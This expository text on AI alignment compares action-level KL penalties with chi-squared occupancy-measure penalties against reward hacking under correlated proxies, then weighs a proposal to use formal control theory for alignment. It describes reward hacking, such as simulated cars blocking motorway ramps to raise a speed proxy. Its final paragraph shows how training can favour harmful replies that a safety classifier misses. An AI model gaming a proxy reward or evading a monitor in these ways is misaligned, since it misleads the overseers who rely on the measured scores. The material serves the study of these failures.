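The usual penalty compares the actions of two policies in the same state, so it can stay small even when the new policy drifts into states that the base policy rarely visits. Suppose the base policy moves the cart at position $x$ by $-0.1x$ at each step, plus a random amount with standard deviation 0.3 m, and a new policy adds a constant 0.1 m to the right. The divergence between their actions is 0.06 nats per step. After many steps, though, the cart's average position has shifted by 1 m, and the distributions of position differ by 1.06 nats. The probability of being past a wall at 2 m rises from 0.2% to 7%.

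Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalize changes in the *occupancy measure*, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over time. They assume that the available reward, the *proxy*, has a correlation $r$ with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. They measure the change with the $\chi^2$ divergence,

$$\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0) = \sum \frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{\mu_0},$$

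and prove that

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac1r\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

with each gain over the base policy in units of that reward's standard deviation. For a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a $\chi^2$ of 1, the true gain is at least 0.375. At a $\chi^2$ of 4, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

The $\chi^2$ divergence also handles heavy tails better than the KL divergence. In the Student's t example, the shift with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats has a $\chi^2$ divergence of about 90, and the shift with a KL divergence of 0.0017 nats has a $\chi^2$ divergence of about 9,000. If the error has finite variance, a limit on $\chi^2$ limits how much reward a policy can gain from the error.

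Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in simulated environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true objective is short commutes. Without a penalty, the controlled cars block the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway speeds up while everyone on the ramps waits. The true rewards, where higher is better, were:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on states and actions |
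|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In the pandemic and insulin tests, the action penalty prevented disaster but essentially did not improve on the base policy. The comparison uses the true reward to choose the best penalty weight for each method, but a designer would not have access to that reward.

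For a chatbot that writes a single reply, a penalty on actions is equivalent to a penalty on occupancy, so only the choice of divergence matters. In that setting, $\chi^2$ scored 16.94, KL 16.81 and the base policy 16.37, which are small differences. The two penalties are no longer equivalent when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, as agents now do.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained with the occupancy penalty still visited states that the base policy never does. In theory the penalty there is infinite, but a neural network has to estimate it, and the original training gave that network too few updates. More updates reduced the problem. They also derive the exact worst case over all true rewards with the assumed correlation,

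$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2},$$

where $g$ is the proxy gain. In the example above, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to 0.46. Policies trained on it had better worst-case scores than those trained with the original penalty.

This guarantee also covers only states the base policy has visited. A correlation measured on those states gives no information about others, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Liu, Sun and Zheng excluded runs that entered unvisited states from the worst-case score and reported their frequency separately, so the score omits the runs that matter most for safety. In the pandemic and insulin tests, the network detected no unvisited states, but they acknowledge that it may have missed rare ones. The correlation is also unknown in practice, so the designer has to guess it.

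### The case for control theory in alignment

Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that formal optimal control should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier objects that much alignment research reports how particular models behaved in particular tests, which makes it hard to compare methods or predict behaviour elsewhere. Stochastic control models uncertainty explicitly and can offer limits that hold with high probability, which Perrier considers more realistic for language models than absolute guarantees.

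A toy model illustrates the proposal. The state is the vector $w$ of the network's weights, the control $u$ is the training update, and a score $y$ measures some property of the output, such as toxicity:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^{\mathsf T}w_t + v_t.$$

When the noise terms $\xi$ and $v$ are Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, this is the LQG problem from the first section. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score, and a linear feedback rule sets the updates.

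Perrier expects the objection that real models have billions of parameters and strongly nonlinear behaviour, and answers that control theory has tools for uncertain systems and that approximate models can still give useful bounds. Perrier also addresses the objection that any formal objective invites exploitation, replying that this applies to every optimization-based method and that robust control can account for the worst case. Both answers are reasonable in principle, but someone still has to show that the ambiguity set contains the real system.

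The toy model shows how far away that is, since the covariance matrix for seven billion weights has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. The steady-state error covariance that the model requires also does not exist, because one score reveals only one direction in the space of weights while training noise accumulates in all the others. Developers can read the weights directly, but they lack the vector $c$, a known and simple relation between weights and behaviour.

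Researchers agree that the cart's state is its position, but they define a language model's state in different ways. Perrier uses the weights, Dalili and colleagues use the activations at one layer, and Kwa and colleagues use the text so far. Each choice simplifies some part of the dynamics. For example, if the state is the text so far, appending a token changes it in a perfectly predictable way. But when the model acts as an agent, what happens next depends on users, websites and other programs, for which no one has a reliable equation or noise model.

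The harmful region is even harder to define. An engineer can measure a wall's position, but whether a text is harmful depends on its meaning and who reads it, so developers use a classifier to approximate the region. Suppose a classifier with no false alarms catches 80% of a base model's harmful replies, and the developer limits flagged replies to 0.1% of the total. At most 0.125% of replies are then harmful. If further training favours harmful replies that the classifier misses, and the share it catches falls to 10%, up to 1% of replies can be harmful while the flagged share stays at 0.1%.
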